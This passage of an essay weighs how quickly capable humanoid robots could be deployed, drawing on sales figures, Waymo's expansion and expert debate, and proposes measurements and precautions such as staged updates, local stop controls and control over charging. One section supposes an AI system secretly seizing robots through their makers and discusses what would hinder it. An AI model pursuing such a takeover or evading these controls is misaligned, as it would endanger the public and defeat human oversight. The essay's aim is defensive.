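A warning of several years is less useful if experts can't forecast sales six months ahead, and even people who follow humanoid sales closely have underestimated them. In January 2026, Morgan Stanley expected sales of 14,000 humanoids in China that year. The bank doubled the forecast and had raised it again by June, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). IDC then counted more than 19,000 shipped in China in the first six months.

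### The case for a slow rollout

The table is based on the assumption that owners would put every robot to work within a year of the software advance. Experience with earlier robots suggests this would take longer.

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee describes visiting George Mason University six years earlier to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunch along the sidewalk at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, since no major breakthrough was missing. The likely reasons are the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, the people needed to maintain them, and low profit margins.

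Waymo's self-driving taxis also spread slowly at first. By September 2026, the service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week that month, only about a quarter more than in late 2025 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo now plans to expand its fleet from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would mean doubling it every six months (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The company will need more than cars to do this, including people to assist them remotely (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

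These examples are weaker evidence against an overhang than they seem. Waymo had to buy each car and fit it with sensors and computers after its software worked, so its expansion is a software-first case. An overhang would remove the delay from buying and equipping the cars, but not the need for remote staff, repairs and permits.

Customers may be slow to trust robots as well. In a panel discussion reported by McKinsey, Robert Playter, then the head of Boston Dynamics, said companies often need two to three years to get used to robots in their buildings before they want more. He added that forecasts of exponential growth rarely allow for this. Boston Dynamics was starting tests with its majority owner, Hyundai, and expected more advanced pilots in 2027 and use in factories around 2028. A power company with no ties to a robot maker would probably not move faster than Hyundai.

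However, customers can get used to robots before the robots are very capable. A factory that has had ten humanoids carrying boxes since 2027 will have trained its staff and dealt with its insurers by 2030. If better software arrived then, much of the delay Playter describes would already be over. The delay would still apply to sites without robots, which today include almost all data centers and substations.

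More generally, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars, even though these are safer than human drivers. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argued that the use of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind its invention. Power plants and high-voltage lines are clearly such areas.

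If Kapoor and colleagues are right, slow organizations would restore much of the warning time that an overhang removes. If owners took three years instead of one to put a million robots to work, people would have three years after the advance to respond. But Kapoor and colleagues also want to find out what delays the benefits of AI and reform it, for example by making drug testing faster. If governments and companies removed such delays for robots, they would lose some of the warning time.

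### Who would not wait for customers

Cotra expects the AI industry to move faster than most, and argues on Planned Obsolescence that barriers would delay it by no more than a couple of years. AI companies don't face the heavy regulation of a consumer industry, they like new technology, and they are already automating as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier automates too slowly, an AI company could take over that part of the work itself.

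This argument is convincing for data centers and fairly convincing for chip factories, where demand far exceeds supply. It is weaker for the electricity industry, which employs many more people and consists mostly of regulated companies that an AI developer can't simply replace. Developers can build their own power plants, but those still need fuel, spare parts and repairs. Cotra calls the length of the delay an open research problem. Her "couple of years" is close to Playter's two to three, so the disagreement is about whether slower industries, such as electricity and mining, would delay the rest.

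An AI system or a state that seized robots through their makers wouldn't have to wait for customers to adopt new software. In that case, warning time ends when robots *can* replace the human labor, even if their owners haven't chosen to use them that way. Slow adoption could even make matters worse, because the number of capable robots would keep growing while owners left the new software unused.

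Anyone who seized robots would still have to get them to where they were needed. A humanoid in Shenzhen with a four-hour battery can't walk to Inner Mongolia to repair a transformer, so somebody would have to transport thousands of robots, along with tools, spare parts and chargers. A state could do this openly and give another reason for it, but an AI system acting in secret would find it much harder, unless companies had already put robots at the important sites.

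People might also fail to recognize the signal when it came. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which many robots work throughout the AI industry, people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable. Data collected in advance would make that easier to judge.

### Measurements that could restore warning

An independent laboratory could buy the best-selling robots each year and score them on a fixed set of repairs, first with skilled operators using the best remote controls available, then with the best software. The operators' score minus the software's would directly estimate the overhang per robot, or H − S in the simple model. The estimate would be low, since even skilled operators don't use all of a robot's physical abilities. At the average price in Koetsier's IDC figures, ten humanoids would cost less than $300,000.

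University laboratories already make such comparisons, but usually for one robot and to test one method, as in the π0.7 experiment with shirts. Epoch AI grades robots on 14 tasks but counts only robots that work autonomously. Nobody seems to publish both scores every year for the same machines. Cotra wants to track how robot hands improve. She wonders whether someone could build a great hand for $100 million and, if so, whether nobody has because it would be unprofitable.

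In a transfer test, a tester could connect a new AI model to a robot it had never controlled, in a building it had never seen, and measure what it could do after an hour, a day and a week. A sharp improvement would be the best early sign that existing robots were about to become useful. AI developers are best placed to run these tests because they have new models months before the public does. Government AI institutes could check the results.

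Anthropic has come closest with Project Fetch, where the robot dog was unfamiliar but the task was only to fetch a ball. Robot companies also publish transfer results, but they choose the robots and tasks themselves. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of long, messy tasks in another field, AI research, because they see a growing gap between how well AI does on problems with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended work. In their first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. An equivalent test for robots would be finding and repairing a fault in a real plant room.

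Makers could report to a register how many of their robots are online, how many have usable hands, and who can send them new software. A maker with a working update system should already have most of this information. Governments could require the reports, as they require owners to register cars and aircraft.

There is no reliable count even of humanoid sales, and researchers disagree about individual companies as well as totals. IDC credits Unitree with roughly 5,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint Research (2026) counts more than 7,000.

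A register would be of little use unless China took part. Chinese makers shipped 95% of humanoids in those six months, and customers in China bought about 78%. An American or European register would therefore cover less than a quarter of the new robots. A list of every robot's location and software would be very useful to an intruder, so it would be safer for governments to publish only totals.

Owners or leasing companies could report how many hours their robots spend working autonomously, working under remote control, and idle. If capable robots were deployed before the software that could run them, autonomous hours would rise late. Remote-control hours could rise earlier, which would show that customers were paying for work the robots were physically capable of but still needed human operators to do.

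California collects similar data on robotaxis, including rides and miles. Hubbard used these figures to show that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which nobody could have worked out from the size of the fleet. No government seems to require such reports for humanoids.

**The number of people AI still needs.** Cotra wants a map of AI's supply chain, which would record which tasks people do and which tasks robots do. Somebody would have to keep it up to date, and AI companies and their suppliers could do much of this, since they know their own staff. A fall in the number of people needed would be the most direct warning, but it would come late if the robots stood idle until the software arrived.

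Researchers who want to collect any of these data may be able to get funding from Coefficient Giving, which invites applications in *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*. The existing work it lists includes Epoch AI's review, a scale of robot autonomy from the research firm SemiAnalysis and a RAND report on averting a "robot catastrophe", but no count of the robots that somebody could command.

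### Precautions

Measurements help only if people can act on them in time, and two fairly simple precautions would give them longer.

The first is to send out updates in stages. A maker could install a new model on a few robots, watch them for some weeks and then update at most 5% of its robots a week, so reaching all of them would take at least 20 more weeks. Software companies often release updates gradually, mainly to catch faults, and humanoid makers with a good update system could easily do the same. Regulators could set a maximum rate for new physical skills, but they would need to exempt security fixes, which should reach every robot quickly. Makers would then have to keep the two kinds of update separate.

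A limit that exists only on the maker's servers wouldn't stop the maker, a government with power over it, or an intruder who controlled those servers. The limit would be much stronger if each robot couldn't install a new model until someone on site pressed a physical button. Owners of large fleets would dislike this, because avoiding site visits is one of the main advantages of updating over a network.

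The other precaution is a local stop control that works without the robot's software or network connection. Industrial arms normally have an emergency stop button that cuts power to the motors. Walking robots are harder to stop safely, because a humanoid that loses power may fall on somebody. Someone also has to get close enough to press the button, which may be dangerous if the robot is under hostile control.

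Control over charging would be a useful backup. Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, so a site manager who could switch off the chargers by hand could disable every robot in the building within an afternoon. Any owner could arrange this today at little cost. It will work less well as more robots become able to swap their own batteries, unless owners lock up the charged spares. There is little research on this subject. Coefficient Giving's note lists as open questions how to monitor and shut down AI systems with bodies, and how far people could prevent attacks on robots already in use.

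The note also discusses whether people could strengthen AI systems' dependence on them. For example, a power company could keep trained crews and manual controls at its substations even after robots had become cheaper. This would help against both sudden and slow advances, since the AI would still need those crews. But it would cost money every year and bring a benefit only if something went wrong. No power company appears to have adopted such a policy for this reason, and some Chinese state-owned enterprises have already ordered humanoid robots for power plants and data centers.
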